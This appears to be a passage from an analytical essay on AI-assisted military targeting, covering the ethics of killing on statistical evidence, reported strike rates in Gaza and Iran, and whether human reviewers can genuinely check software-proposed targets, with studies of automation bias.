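The first premise needs the word "deliberately", because most people accept that an attack on a military target may sometimes kill bystanders who are not liable. Some theorists doubt that liability can guide soldiers. *Limiting the Killing in War* argues that soldiers cannot know how far each adversary is morally responsible for fighting, so rules based on individual rights are "hypocritical and/or unworkable". *Article 51 Self-Defence Against Individuals* summarises the philosopher Michael Walzer's older view that war is a confrontation between groups, with rules of its own. But even if soldiers may kill any enemy fighter regardless of his personal guilt, they still need the target to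 be an enemy fighter. The premise therefore still holds if belonging to the enemy's forces is enough to make someone liable.

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone liable. "Revisionists" say it is posing an unjust threat, as Chapa explains, while the traditional answer is membership of a fighting force. On both views, liability depends on a fact about the target. The second premise is harder to defend if people's rights depend on the evidence that others have. On this evidence-relative view, a commander with good enough evidence does not wrong the baker by killing him, whereas on a fact-relative view the baker keeps his rights however strong the evidence against him. Helen Frowe takes a middle position, that a defender may act on a reasonable belief but still infringes an innocent person's rights if the belief is mistaken. On her view, the baker's family would have a complaint even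 if the commander acted permissibly.

Bolinger (2019), in *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions*, argues that the evidence-relative view does not permit killing on statistical evidence. She imagines that a villain locks a woman in a room with a man, Alan. If both are alive in five minutes, the villain will toss a coin and kill the woman if it lands heads. The woman may not kill Alan to escape that 50% risk of death, and Bolinger thinks this hardly changes if the woman is 60% confident that Alan arranged the whole thing. The two possible mistakes are not equally serious, because killing an innocent person is much harder to justify than letting one die.

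Bolinger also argues that a man should not lose his right against attack because of facts he cannot control. The baker did not choose his cousins. Nor do men choose their age and sex, although US drone strikes sometimes targeted "military-aged males" who lived in a particular town, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*

The third premise is ambiguous. Resemblance tracks liability in the sense that fighters are more common among people with high scores than among people with low ones. In the sense that matters to Thomson and Enoch, the premise is true of some scores and false of others, depending on which features go into the score. For example, calls that pass on orders track what a man does, unlike calls between brothers.

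The conclusion also doesn't follow from the three premises, because someone could accept them all and still say that a 95% chance of liability is enough to justify killing. The argument needs the further premise that nobody may kill on evidence that makes liability very probable but does not track it.

Enoch and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that further premise. They ask parents to choose which legal system their children will live under. System A convicts only on sensitive evidence. System B also accepts other evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues think choosing A would be a kind of fetishism.

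They defend the courts' suspicion of statistics on practical grounds instead. If a court will convict John whatever he does, he has no reason to buy a ticket. Similarly, in war, a young man gains less by refusing to join if the software will mark him because his brother is a fighter. The argument is weaker if he doesn't know what the software counts, and he may have other reasons to stay out. But an army presumably wants such men to believe that staying out will keep them safe.

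### Uncertainty, trials and fewer mistakes

Soldiers can never be certain whom they are killing. Thorne recounts how marines shot a young girl in a car they believed was a bomb. If the car had been a bomb and they had held their fire, many of them might have died.

In Thomson's example, someone whose friend asks whether there is cold chicken in the icebox can say yes from memory, but should get up and look if a mistake would be terrible for the friend. How sure a person has to be depends on how much worse it is to act on a false belief than to fail to act on a true one. For the marines, both outcomes were terrible and there was little time to look. A junior suspect asleep at home is usually no immediate danger to anyone, so the attacker has time to look. Uncertainty excuses acting on weak evidence in an emergency, but it doesn't justify doing so routinely.

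Another reply is that war is not a trial, because a commander is not punishing anyone and soldiers may kill a conscript who is guilty of nothing. This is a good reason not to demand courtroom proof before every attack, and Ross rejects blanket criticism of bare statistics even in court. But the puzzle also arises outside courts, as in the cases of the lottery ticket and Bolinger's defender. The reply shows that the target need not be guilty, but it doesn't settle whether he is a fighter, which the evidence was supposed to establish.

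The most serious reply is that civilians are owed whichever method kills fewest of them. Thorne argues that soldiers have a duty to minimise the harm they can foresee, and that AI lets them foresee more of it. Lahmann (2025), in *Self-determination in the age of algorithmic warfare*, quotes researchers who call it "irresponsible and unethical" not to use machine learning in war, though he is sceptical himself. The reply is compelling in the same way as the choice between System A and System B. If using a score halved civilian deaths, it would be hard to tell the people who survived as a result that the military should have used better-connected evidence, even though some of them would then have died.

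The number of mistakes depends on the length of the list as well as its accuracy. Suppose analysts working by hand name 1,000 suspects and are wrong about 20% of them, while software names 37,000 and is wrong about 10%. The software is wrong half as often, yet it endangers 3,700 civilians instead of 200. To claim that greater accuracy makes the software morally better, a military would have to use it to check roughly the same number of targets, or show that the extra attacks prevented enough harm to justify the extra mistakes.

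It also matters who suffers the mistakes. Parents who choose System B presumably assume that their child is as likely as any other to benefit, but an ambulance driver cannot assume that, because the software's errors fall mainly on people with contacts like his. Bolinger argues that when many people treat the same visible trait as a sign of danger, those who have it run the risk everywhere they go, and that this is an additional wrong to them. Scores can concentrate risk in the same way, even when the traits are recorded in a database and not visible. An ambulance driver could reasonably prefer a method that makes slightly more mistakes but spreads them more evenly.

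### Is a uniform any different?

Soldiers have always relied on indicators to identify the enemy. A uniform does not prove that its wearer will fight, since he may be a clerk, a soldier about to desert, or a civilian wearing a looted jacket against the cold. Renic and Schwarz (2023), who oppose autonomous weapons, accept in *Crimes of Dispassion* that classifying enemies is as old as war and that armies often use uniforms to do it. They observe that armies increasingly use data instead when the enemy is hard to recognise.

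One possible difference is that the wearer chooses a uniform to signal his status. Bolinger's work offers some support for this. She allows that group membership can be good evidence when people choose to join, as they often do with violent gangs, because the disposition that leads someone to join may also lead him to attack. But conscripts don't choose their uniforms, and soldiers are allowed to attack them too, so the wearer's choice can't be the whole explanation.

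It matters more that civilians have a choice. Everyone knows what a uniform means, so a civilian can avoid being mistaken for a soldier on that basis by not wearing one. Militaries do not publish the features used in a targeting score, and even if they did, the baker could not stop being related to his cousins. A uniform also does well on both philosophical tests. A man normally wears it because he is in the army, and most probably would not wear it otherwise.

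Defenders of scoring can fairly object that guerrillas remove this sign on purpose and so force their enemy to look for others. Although the baker did nothing to cause this problem, the guerrillas' conduct does entitle an attacker to look for substitutes that work like a uniform. A shared surname or street does not work like one at all, but a radio that transmits on the armed group's own network comes close, because someone carries it as part of his role and civilians can leave it alone.

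### Dignity and systematic killing

The objections so far concern mistakes. Renic and Schwarz raise one that would apply even if everyone on the list were a fighter. They are writing about autonomous weapons, but Schwarz extends the criticism to Lavender and the Gospel in Tank's interview *Elke Schwarz*. She says these systems "marginalise human agency" although they are not autonomous weapons.

Renic and Schwarz worry about killing in which people are sorted into fixed categories and then targeted category by category. In the Second Boer War, British commanders measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, American units had to produce body counts, and loose black clothing could be enough to make someone a suspected enemy. In the US drone programme, according to an intelligence source they quote, analysts stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector".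 They also discuss the Nazi camps, but deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide.

They think this process damages the people who kill as well as those who die. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described three conditions that weaken inhibitions against violence.

- Authorisation: someone with authority orders or approves the killing, so those who carry it out feel less responsible.
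- Routinisation: the work becomes a procedure, with few moments at which anyone would ask whether it is right.
- Dehumanisation: the killers stop seeing the victims as people.

Renic and Schwarz argue that an autonomous weapon takes on the role of the authority, because operators defer to calculations they do not understand. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) uses Kelman's ideas in a similar warning about "moral deskilling", the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice.

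A bomb does the same physical harm whether a person or a machine selected the target. Renic and Schwarz therefore argue that the offence to dignity lies in how the target is selected, because a system that cannot weigh a person's moral worth treats him as an object to classify. The legal scholar Christof Heyns, whom they cite, argues that someone facing a machine has no chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity.

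Critics doubt that this is a separate wrong. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observe that opponents of these weapons have struggled to explain why it should matter to a combatant whether a machine or a person kills him. They ask whether the same concerns apply to long-distance weapons that people control. A soldier under artillery fire, for example, cannot appeal to the gunner either. Kevin Jon Heller, the legal scholar who assessed the drone signatures, says that autonomous weapons make no decisions and only execute rules that people have programmed. The roboticist Ronald Arkin points out that a machine can be built without the anger and frustration that lead soldiers to commit crimes. Renic and Schwarz agree that passion causes many atrocities, but reply that some of the worst have been cold and organised.

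Renic and Schwarz's historical examples are weaker evidence than they appear. Racism played a part in the colonial wars, and commanders in Vietnam wanted as many dead as possible. Either could have led to atrocities without any elaborate system of classification. Armies also use systems to restrain themselves, such as no-strike lists, and Renic and Schwarz accept that not all systematic warfare is objectionable.

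The argument is more convincing as a description of how officers should treat a proposal. An officer who reads a man's file and asks whether there is reason to kill him gives that man the individual consideration that Renic and Schwarz want, even if software proposed him as a target. Listening for a male voice and approving the strike after 20 seconds falls short of that. If the man is a fighter, closer consideration will not save him, and people who think that only outcomes matter will see nothing wrong with the quick approval. But closer consideration could save the next man, because an officer who is used to asking whether there is reason to kill someone is more likely to notice when there is none.

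### Living under constant surveillance

Scoring a whole population also harms people whom the software never marks. Balloons and drones monitor all of Gaza constantly, according to Israeli military statements that Lahmann cites, and many cameras in the West Bank have facial recognition. Such surveillance can also lead to prison. After a series of knife attacks in 2015, Israel reportedly analysed young Palestinians' social media posts along with other intelligence, and detained a large number of minors whom it accused of planning attacks.

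Lahmann argues that this surveillance violates the Palestinians' right to self-determination. One main use of the software is to detect behaviour that departs from the usual pattern. Political action is often unplanned and departs from that pattern too, as when people gather after a funeral and decide to march. Drawing on the political theorists Rosa Luxemburg and Hannah Arendt, he holds that a people cannot govern itself without the freedom to act spontaneously, and that people lose this freedom when any unusual act may look like a threat.

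He also argues that the law's demand for verified targets gives armed forces a respectable reason to collect ever more data. This is a problem for people who object to weak statistical evidence, because better evidence, such as footage of a man at a launch site, often requires closer surveillance. To learn that a man calls a fighter every night because they are brothers, the military may have to listen to their calls, and may overhear the rest of the family too.

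A resident of Gaza might well prefer being watched to being bombed by mistake. If the extra information mainly cleared people whom the software had wrongly marked, that would be a strong argument for collecting the data. But the military can also use the same data to find new targets, and residents have no say in how it is used.

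## How much faster have strikes become?

Press accounts often confuse three counts: the targets a military's staff and software produce, the targets its officers approve, and the targets its forces hit. The number of strikes is a fourth count, because one strike may use several bombs and several strikes may hit the same target, as Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) explains. Militaries announce how many targets they hit and sometimes how many they produce, but hardly ever how many they approve, so outsiders can't tell how often officers reject a proposed target.

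### Gaza: from 50 targets a year to 100 a day

The best-known figure comes from Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023. In Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, he said that Israel used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that its new targeting directorate produced 100 in a day during the May 2021 war. He said forces attacked half of the new targets.

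Taken literally, Kochavi's figures amount to a 730-fold increase. But he compared ordinary years with days of open fighting, when fighters leave cover and fire rockets. A senior Israeli officer told The Times of Israel that "in war, the enemy behaves differently and creates new opportunities". The directorate also had hundreds of staff. While still in office, Kochavi made a more modest claim, reported by the news agency JNS, that a year's worth of targets now took "a month or two", which is six to twelve times faster. A lecturer whom Brumfiel interviewed estimated that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel might produce 200 in about 11 days, making it roughly 50 to 110 times faster. Production clearly rose a great deal, but these are all estimates by individuals, and they measure different things.

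Israel had attacked over 12,000 targets by early November 2023, according to an Israeli air force announcement carried by Defense Mirror. The Times of Israel gave that number separately from the 1,200 new targets that intelligence staff had identified since the ground offensive began a week earlier. The headline of Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* wrongly says that Israeli intelligence identified the 12,000 targets, though the article itself says that Israel struck them.

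On 1 January 2024, Israel's armed forces, the IDF (2024), put the number of targets hit at more than 22,000. Three months later, the IDF's *Operational Targets* (2024) put the number hit from the air alone at about 32,000. It also reported that the intelligence directorate's target centre had marked just over 3,600 targets during the war, on top of those marked earlier. That is about 20 a day, far below the 150 a day that Ynetnews had reported in November. If forces hit each of the 3,600 once, those targets would account for about 11% of the 32,000. The rest were probably targets from older lists, repeat attacks, and targets that troops or drone crews spotted and called in.

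The figure of 3,600 cannot include everything that software contributed. Lavender alone reportedly marked up to 37,000 people, so the centre must have counted something narrower, and software may also have helped build the older lists. Still, the figure is a good reason not to treat all 32,000 targets as the wartime output of one system.

### Twenty people and a thousand decisions

The main American figure measures staffing rather than speed. Probasco reported that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The older cell handled urgent targets and was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history. But the corps matched it in exercises, where units fired at practice targets. Satellites and military networks also improved over the two decades between the cases,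 regardless of AI.

Probasco also reports that army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour. Those decisions include dismissing targets, so a unit that rejected 990 proposed targets and attacked ten in an hour would meet the goal. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* puts "1,000 targets per hour" in its headline, which readers could mistake for a rate of attack.

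According to GZERO Media (2026), Katrina Manson, the journalist who wrote a book about Maven, says the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had large language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS cites an anonymous official in her book as the source for the same fivefold gain, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. No public test supports either the fivefold or the tenfold gain.

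### Iran: the first day and the next five weeks

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. An unnamed US official told Fox News that there were nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. RBC-Ukraine's *US massive operation* traces this figure to a social media post by one of the channel's reporters. The War Zone attributes all of these strikes to US forces, but the Institute for the Study of War (2026) attributes them to both countries combined. The difference is large, because Israel said it hit 500 targets that day.

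General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a firmer figure when he told a press briefing that the operation struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours (US Department of War, *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'*, 2026). Airwars also puts the rate at about 1,000 targets a day, but this is a cautious estimate for both countries over the first four days.

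US strikes slowed after the first day. The table uses running totals that US officials announced, as reported by Airwars, DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), JNS (2026) and Breaking Defense.

| Date | Targets hit by US forces so far | Daily average since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| After 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 March | 2,000 | 330 |
| 11 March | 5,500 | 500 |
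| 21 March | 8,000 | 250 |
| End of the 38-day campaign | 13,000 | 300 |

Even so, few air campaigns have approached that pace. Airwars calculates that Israel hit about 480 targets a day in Gaza in the first weeks after 7 October 2023. In Lebanon in September 2024, Israel announced that it had hit 1,600 targets in one day, but 280 on a day later that week. The US-led coalition against Islamic State took six months to hit 3,000 targets.

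### Which steps did software shorten?

On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper said that AI tools could turn "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He didn't name the tools or the processes. His claim is plausible for sifting data, which he had just mentioned, but it can't apply to a whole attack, since an aircraft may need an hour just to reach its target.

The clearest speedup is in searching images, where software now does the first review. A technology chief at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

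Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven, said his people once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. On those figures, an analyst who spent an hour on a case spent less than two minutes analysing the data. If software gathered the data instantly, the analyst could finish 33 cases an hour and still spend the same amount of time analysing each one. That was already very little time, but the work could become much faster without reducing it further.

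Software also matches weapons to targets. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. In the Iran war, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven identified the unit best placed to strike and drafted options for the direction of attack and the munitions. Israel's directorate built an app called Benji early in the Gaza war to assign bombs, missiles or shells to targets. Paperwork has become quicker too, as Maven forwards strike requests and helps staff check what intelligence they may share with allies.

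Other steps take as long as they did before. Crews still have to load bombs and fly to the target, and somebody has to watch a building long enough to learn who uses it. Staff have to judge whether the target is lawful and the expected civilian harm acceptable. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Manson, who said that people had been involved at six points in the decision cycle and that computers were replacing them at three. The commander still made the final decision. Her account rests on reporting from 2023 and 2024, so the number may have changed.

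The steps that software doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. Suppose an attack once took ten hours. Finding the target, combining the data, choosing a weapon and sending the request took eight hours, verifying the target and assessing civilian harm took one, and the aircraft took another to arrive. If software cuts the eight hours to eight seconds, the attack still takes just over two hours, so it is only about five times faster. To go much faster, the force has to keep aircraft overhead or spend less time on verification.

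### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

Angelo's *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (2026) quotes Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University, as saying that the speed and volume of the strikes on Iran would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, Stanley also credited AI with helping to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*, the Pentagon submitted the declaration to help block a lawsuit over pollution from the data centres of xAI, one of its AI suppliers. The number of targets agrees with other official counts, but the credit he gave to AI deserves more caution because the Pentagon's argument depended on AI being indispensable.

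Manson is more careful, telling Hendrix that the 1,000 targets in a day don't "have to be because of AI". There are at least three other explanations.

Both countries had prepared their targets in advance. Caine said the opening salvos hit hundreds of preplanned targets, following months and in some cases years of planning. Israel's list had grown by hundreds of percent since its 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, according to Ynetnews' *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran*. After more than a week of fighting, only "dozens" of the targets Israel had struck were not already on the list. This would also explain why the pace was highest on the first day in both Iran and Lebanon. Such a list lets a force attack quickly, but its entries go out of date. On the first day in Iran, a strike hit a girls' school next to a military base, reportedly because of outdated intelligence.

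The attackers also had more aircraft and bombs. The United States spent the 30 days before the war moving in hundreds of fighters, two aircraft carriers and a steady supply of munitions. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that Israel sent over 200 aircraft in the opening attack and had dropped more than 1,200 bombs by the next morning. Hayman and Kaduri (2023) describe how Israel, under Kochavi, had invested in intelligence and also expanded its stock of bombs so that the air force could strike many targets.

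Strikes may also have become easier to approve. *Operation Epic Fury Update* (SOF News, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" at the Pentagon's briefing on 2 March. He didn't say which rules had changed, so the effect on the number of strikes is unknown. There is better evidence from Gaza, where Israel's decision after 7 October to target every member of Hamas's armed wing required no improvement in software.

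Comparing Iran with Yemen helps separate these causes. US Central Command already had Maven when it bombed the Houthi movement in Yemen in 2025, yet it hit fewer than 20 targets a day over 52 days. In Iran it averaged about 340 a day, some 18 times as many. Even the fivefold gain that Manson's source attributes to language models would not account for that difference. The Houthis are a smaller enemy, and the United States used far less force against them.

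If Maven could process 5,000 targets a day, as reported, and US forces hit 340, processing probably did not limit the campaign. Breaking Defense reports that peak daily use of tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, rose by 4,425% during the war. This measures how heavily staff used the models, and it could include a great deal of logistics and routine writing. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what the tools did.

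The software still mattered, probably most by letting a small staff prepare long target lists and keep them up to date. It may have helped to build the lists before the war, so some of its effect may have come during planning. The number of aircraft and the decisions of political leaders determined how many bombs fell on a given day. To estimate the software's contribution as a percentage, researchers would need to know when each target was first listed and how long each step took, and neither military has published that.

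### The military case for speed

Some targets disappear within minutes. Ynetnews describes a Hamas squad that was preparing to fire an anti-tank missile at Israeli troops when a sensor detected it. Within six minutes, intelligence staff had confirmed the squad's position and a nearby jet had destroyed it. With a slower process, the soldiers might have been killed. Mobile launchers in Iran could also fire and then move. Caine said that after ten days Iran's ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90% and its drone attacks by 83%. That drop must have spared people in the areas under attack, but the amount of bombing may have contributed more to it than the speed of targeting.

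Commanders also have too few analysts. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces had left a lot of information "on the floor" because they couldn't process it. Enemies are automating too, and an army that takes minutes to respond to an automated weapon may lose. Ross Coffman, a retired US general, said that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran want weapons that fire by themselves when a sensor detects movement.

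These arguments are strong for launchers, missile crews and battles between armies. They don't fit a junior suspect asleep at home, or most of the targets on Israel's list for Iran, which were buildings, according to the military source who spoke to Ynetnews. The argument for buildings is that hitting many headquarters at once prevents the enemy from reorganising, which the same source called "systemic disruption". That is a reason to strike a long list quickly, but staff could still have taken months to check the list beforehand.

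The most ambitious claim is that faster targeting will deter wars or shorten them. Manson is doubtful and recalls Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker who argued in 1899, about 15 years before the trench warfare of the First World War, that better weapons would lead to long stalemates. After six months in Gaza, Israel had hit 32,000 targets and was still fighting. In April 2026 Manson cited former defense secretary Jim Mattis's remark that "targetry" is no substitute for strategy, and observed that the United States had not achieved its stated aims in Iran despite the number of targets it had hit.

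### Does capacity create its own demand?

In earlier campaigns, a shortage of targets slowed the bombing. Airwars cites +972 Magazine's finding that, before October 2023, attacking 100 to 200 targets a day left Israel's air force with no targets of military value. A military in that position has to pause, hit the same places again, or find new kinds of target. Software makes the last option much easier.

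In Gaza, junior fighters became a new kind of target. The work of building each case by hand had unintentionally protected these men, and often their families. Once software could supply the names, commanders came to expect them, and according to Abraham's sources, staff lowered the threshold for adding someone to the list when it ran short.

But the policy of pursuing junior fighters came before the automated lists, so demand for targets also creates the capacity to produce them. The two can reinforce each other, because a policy of attacking every member is only practical with a machine that can list them, and a commander who has such a machine is more likely to consider the policy.

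Iran is a less certain example. Ynetnews' source said Israel now had targets there that "didn't interest us" in June 2025, such as the government's internal security forces. Israel added them because it now wanted to break the government's control, and better software may have had little to do with it. On 11 March, when US forces had hit about 5,500 targets, President Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target". US forces went on to hit another 7,500. Trump may have been exaggerating, and Iran kept moving its launchers, which created new targets. Staff may also have worked their way down to less important targets. If so, Schmitt and Schauss's sliding scale would require more certainty about those later targets, but lowering the threshold for adding targets to a list provides less certainty.

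## Can a person still check the machine's proposal?

An officer has checked a proposed target only if the check could have led the officer to reject it. Someone who reads a name and a rating and then presses a button satisfies the rule that a person must make the decision, but would also have approved a wrong name. A real check has five requirements.

- Time: the reviewer has enough minutes to study the evidence about this target.
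- Access to the underlying data: the reviewer can open the calls, images or reports behind the score.
- Independent evidence: at least one source is separate from the data the software used, so that it does not repeat the software's mistakes.
- Knowledge of the system's errors: the reviewer knows how often the software is wrong and in what kinds of case.
- Freedom to refuse: the reviewer can say no without missing a quota or angering a superior.

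If one of these is missing, the others can be useless. An analyst who has an hour to review the score but no access to the call records cannot check it.

### Twenty seconds and a male voice

Common Dreams, an American news site, reprinted longer extracts from the testimony of B., the senior officer who told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect. B. said that staff at first made sure the machine "didn't get confused", but later relied on it and confirmed only that the target was a man. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

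The table compares the officers' testimony with the IDF's statement to The Guardian and with remarks by IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani, which Space War published.

| Requirement | The officers' account | The military's account |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 20 seconds for a junior suspect | No figure |
| Underlying data | No duty to examine the raw intelligence | Analysts use a variety of sources |
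| Independent evidence | A male voice | Analysts must conduct "independent examinations" |
| Knowledge of errors | About 10% wrong, often because a phone had changed hands | No error rate |
| Freedom to refuse | Blanket approval to adopt the lists, and superiors demanding more names | An intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve |

According to the officers, reviewers knew something about the errors but did not use that knowledge. A son or brother carrying the target's phone would pass a check for a male voice. Staff were already listening to the voice, so they could have checked whether it was the target's if they had a recording to compare it with.

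The military's statement describes what its directives require, and B. describes what he did, so both could be true. RUSI notes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the Israeli systems. The second approval that Shoshani described would help only if the commander looked at something new. B. mentioned one further step, an examination of collateral damage, but that concerns the people around the target, not whether the target is a fighter.

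Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. But the two accounts are compatible, because a commander who accepts a 10% error rate in advance gives reviewers little reason to spend more than a few seconds on each name.

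B.'s figures suggest that he was not short of time. He said he handled "dozens" of targets a day. If that means 50, at 20 seconds each he spent about 17 minutes a day on all of them, while a 12-hour shift would have allowed more than 14 minutes for each. He may have had many other duties, but another officer quoted by Common Dreams said it was not worthwhile to invest "manpower and time" in junior suspects, which describes a choice about priorities. Asaf Lubin, a law professor and former Israeli intelligence analyst, told Arab News that 20 seconds makes substantive human input "near impossible".

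### How many minutes does each target get?

The US 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven with about 20 people in exercises, hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour. If 20 people review 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, they have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 person-minutes, or 14.4 person-minutes per target. If all the targets arrive in a single hour and must be reviewed within it, they have 1,200 person-minutes, or 1.2 per target.

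These averages assume that each of the 20 people works alone, does nothing but review and never takes a break. The table shows how the time changes with other assumptions.

| Arrangement | 1,000 targets in 12 hours | 1,000 targets in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, one per target | 14.4 minutes | 72 seconds |
| 10 reviewers, two per target | 3.6 minutes for each reader | 18 seconds for each reader |
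| 20 reviewers, one per target, for the most doubtful tenth only | 144 minutes | 12 minutes |

With half the staff busy elsewhere and two people reading each file, the faster pace leaves less time for each review than B. said he took. Reviewers also tire. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that tired operators became more confident in their false alarms, so reviews at the end of a 12-hour shift are probably less reliable than those at the start.

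Reviewers could check only the doubtful cases, but someone has to decide which cases those are. If the software selects them by its own confidence scores, nobody reviews the mistakes that score high. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 proposals wrongly target civilians, and the software marks 100 proposals as doubtful, including 40 of the wrong ones. Reviewers who catch all 40 still leave 60 civilians among the 900 targets that nobody examined. The ambulance driver from the invented town would be one of them if his profile scored well above the threshold. A better rule might select cases by how much harm a mistake would do, for example by sending every proposed strike on a family home to a reviewer.

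The averages can also understate the time available to check harder cases. The corps' goal counted dismissals as decisions, and an analyst can take only a few seconds to dismiss a tractor that the software has marked as a launcher. If 990 of the 1,000 cases take ten seconds each, the team has more than 100 person-minutes for each of the remaining ten.

*Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* (Faris, 2026) argues that human control is limited by how many options the algorithm produces in the time people have to question them, rather than by how sophisticated the algorithm is. Time does matter, but more of it would not help a reviewer who has no independent evidence.

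### What happened when cadets received wrong advice?

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested for both among 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

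Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. They gave an answer, received advice supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then keep their answer or switch. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

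Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets also switched more often when the AI was well tested (8.5%) than when it was still in testing (4.6%), but this difference had little effect on the public.

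The public therefore over-trusted the AI about twice as often as the cadets did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of training. The groups answered three years apart, and the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice images right, compared with 52% for the public, where guessing would get about 50%. People who are close to guessing have good reason to take advice, so the difference in skill could also explain the gap. The adjustment for practice scores makes skill less likely to explain the whole gap, though it may not capture every difference in skill.

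The evidence on under-trust is weaker. Kahn and colleagues count a failure to follow correct AI advice as algorithm aversion, and they report it in about 45% of trials for both groups. But that figure apparently includes people whose first answer was already right. Since about half of the advice was correct, 45% of all trials is roughly 90% of the trials with correct advice. Most of the cadets in those trials had probably agreed with the AI from the start, so the result does not show that either group distrusted it.

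The experiment grew out of a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults by Horowitz and Kahn, who found that over-reliance was greatest among people who knew a little about AI and lower among those who knew more. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes an older pair of experiments that simulated the decision to kill, in which advice that was in fact random cut people's accuracy by about 20%. Participants were less willing to reverse their judgement when they had identified someone as a civilian than as an enemy. This difference is reassuring, but it helps only if the person makes an identification before the machine does.

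The cadets saw the original image, made up their own minds before receiving advice, and had not been told to adopt the AI's answers, advantages that B. reportedly lacked. If a military instructs its staff to accept a list, as Abraham's sources said happened, the staff may approve wrong names even without any psychological bias. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction and attribute such errors to the organisation's decisions rather than to the individual operator.

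### Does time pressure make people trust the machine more?

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair was the same person. Participants answered once alone and again after seeing the answer of a simulated facial recognition system. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time, close to the 90% that Israeli officers reported for Lavender.

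The system's help raised accuracy at every speed, and the gain was largest under the greatest time pressure. But people with its help still did worse than the system alone, because they overruled some of its correct answers and failed to correct many of its wrong ones. A human reviewer can therefore lower the average accuracy of a good system without removing its dangerous errors. However, the experiment tested error correction on only two wrong answers at each speed, and an earlier run with easier faces found no significant effect.

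Experts can also be misled by a machine's suggestions. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for a genetic test. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of the assisted assessments it led a specialist to replace a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger, and the specialists relied on the AI more. More experienced specialists relied on it less.

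Other studies suggest that more time does not always help. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency clinicians, cites an experiment in which people accepted AI advice more often when they had longer to decide. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated for longer were better at resisting wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. Higher stakes tended to make them defer more to the AI even when it was wrong, although that difference was not statistically significant. None of these experiments reproduces a targeting cell, where the consequences are real and superiors are waiting, but they cast doubt on the assumption that a reviewer will become sceptical just because a life is at stake.

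In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, participants who received moral advice from an AI about military decisions often questioned its authority, and none reported following it blindly. But a targeting system usually produces a factual claim, such as that a man belongs to an armed group. An officer who would never accept a computer's moral advice about killing may still accept its identification of a target.

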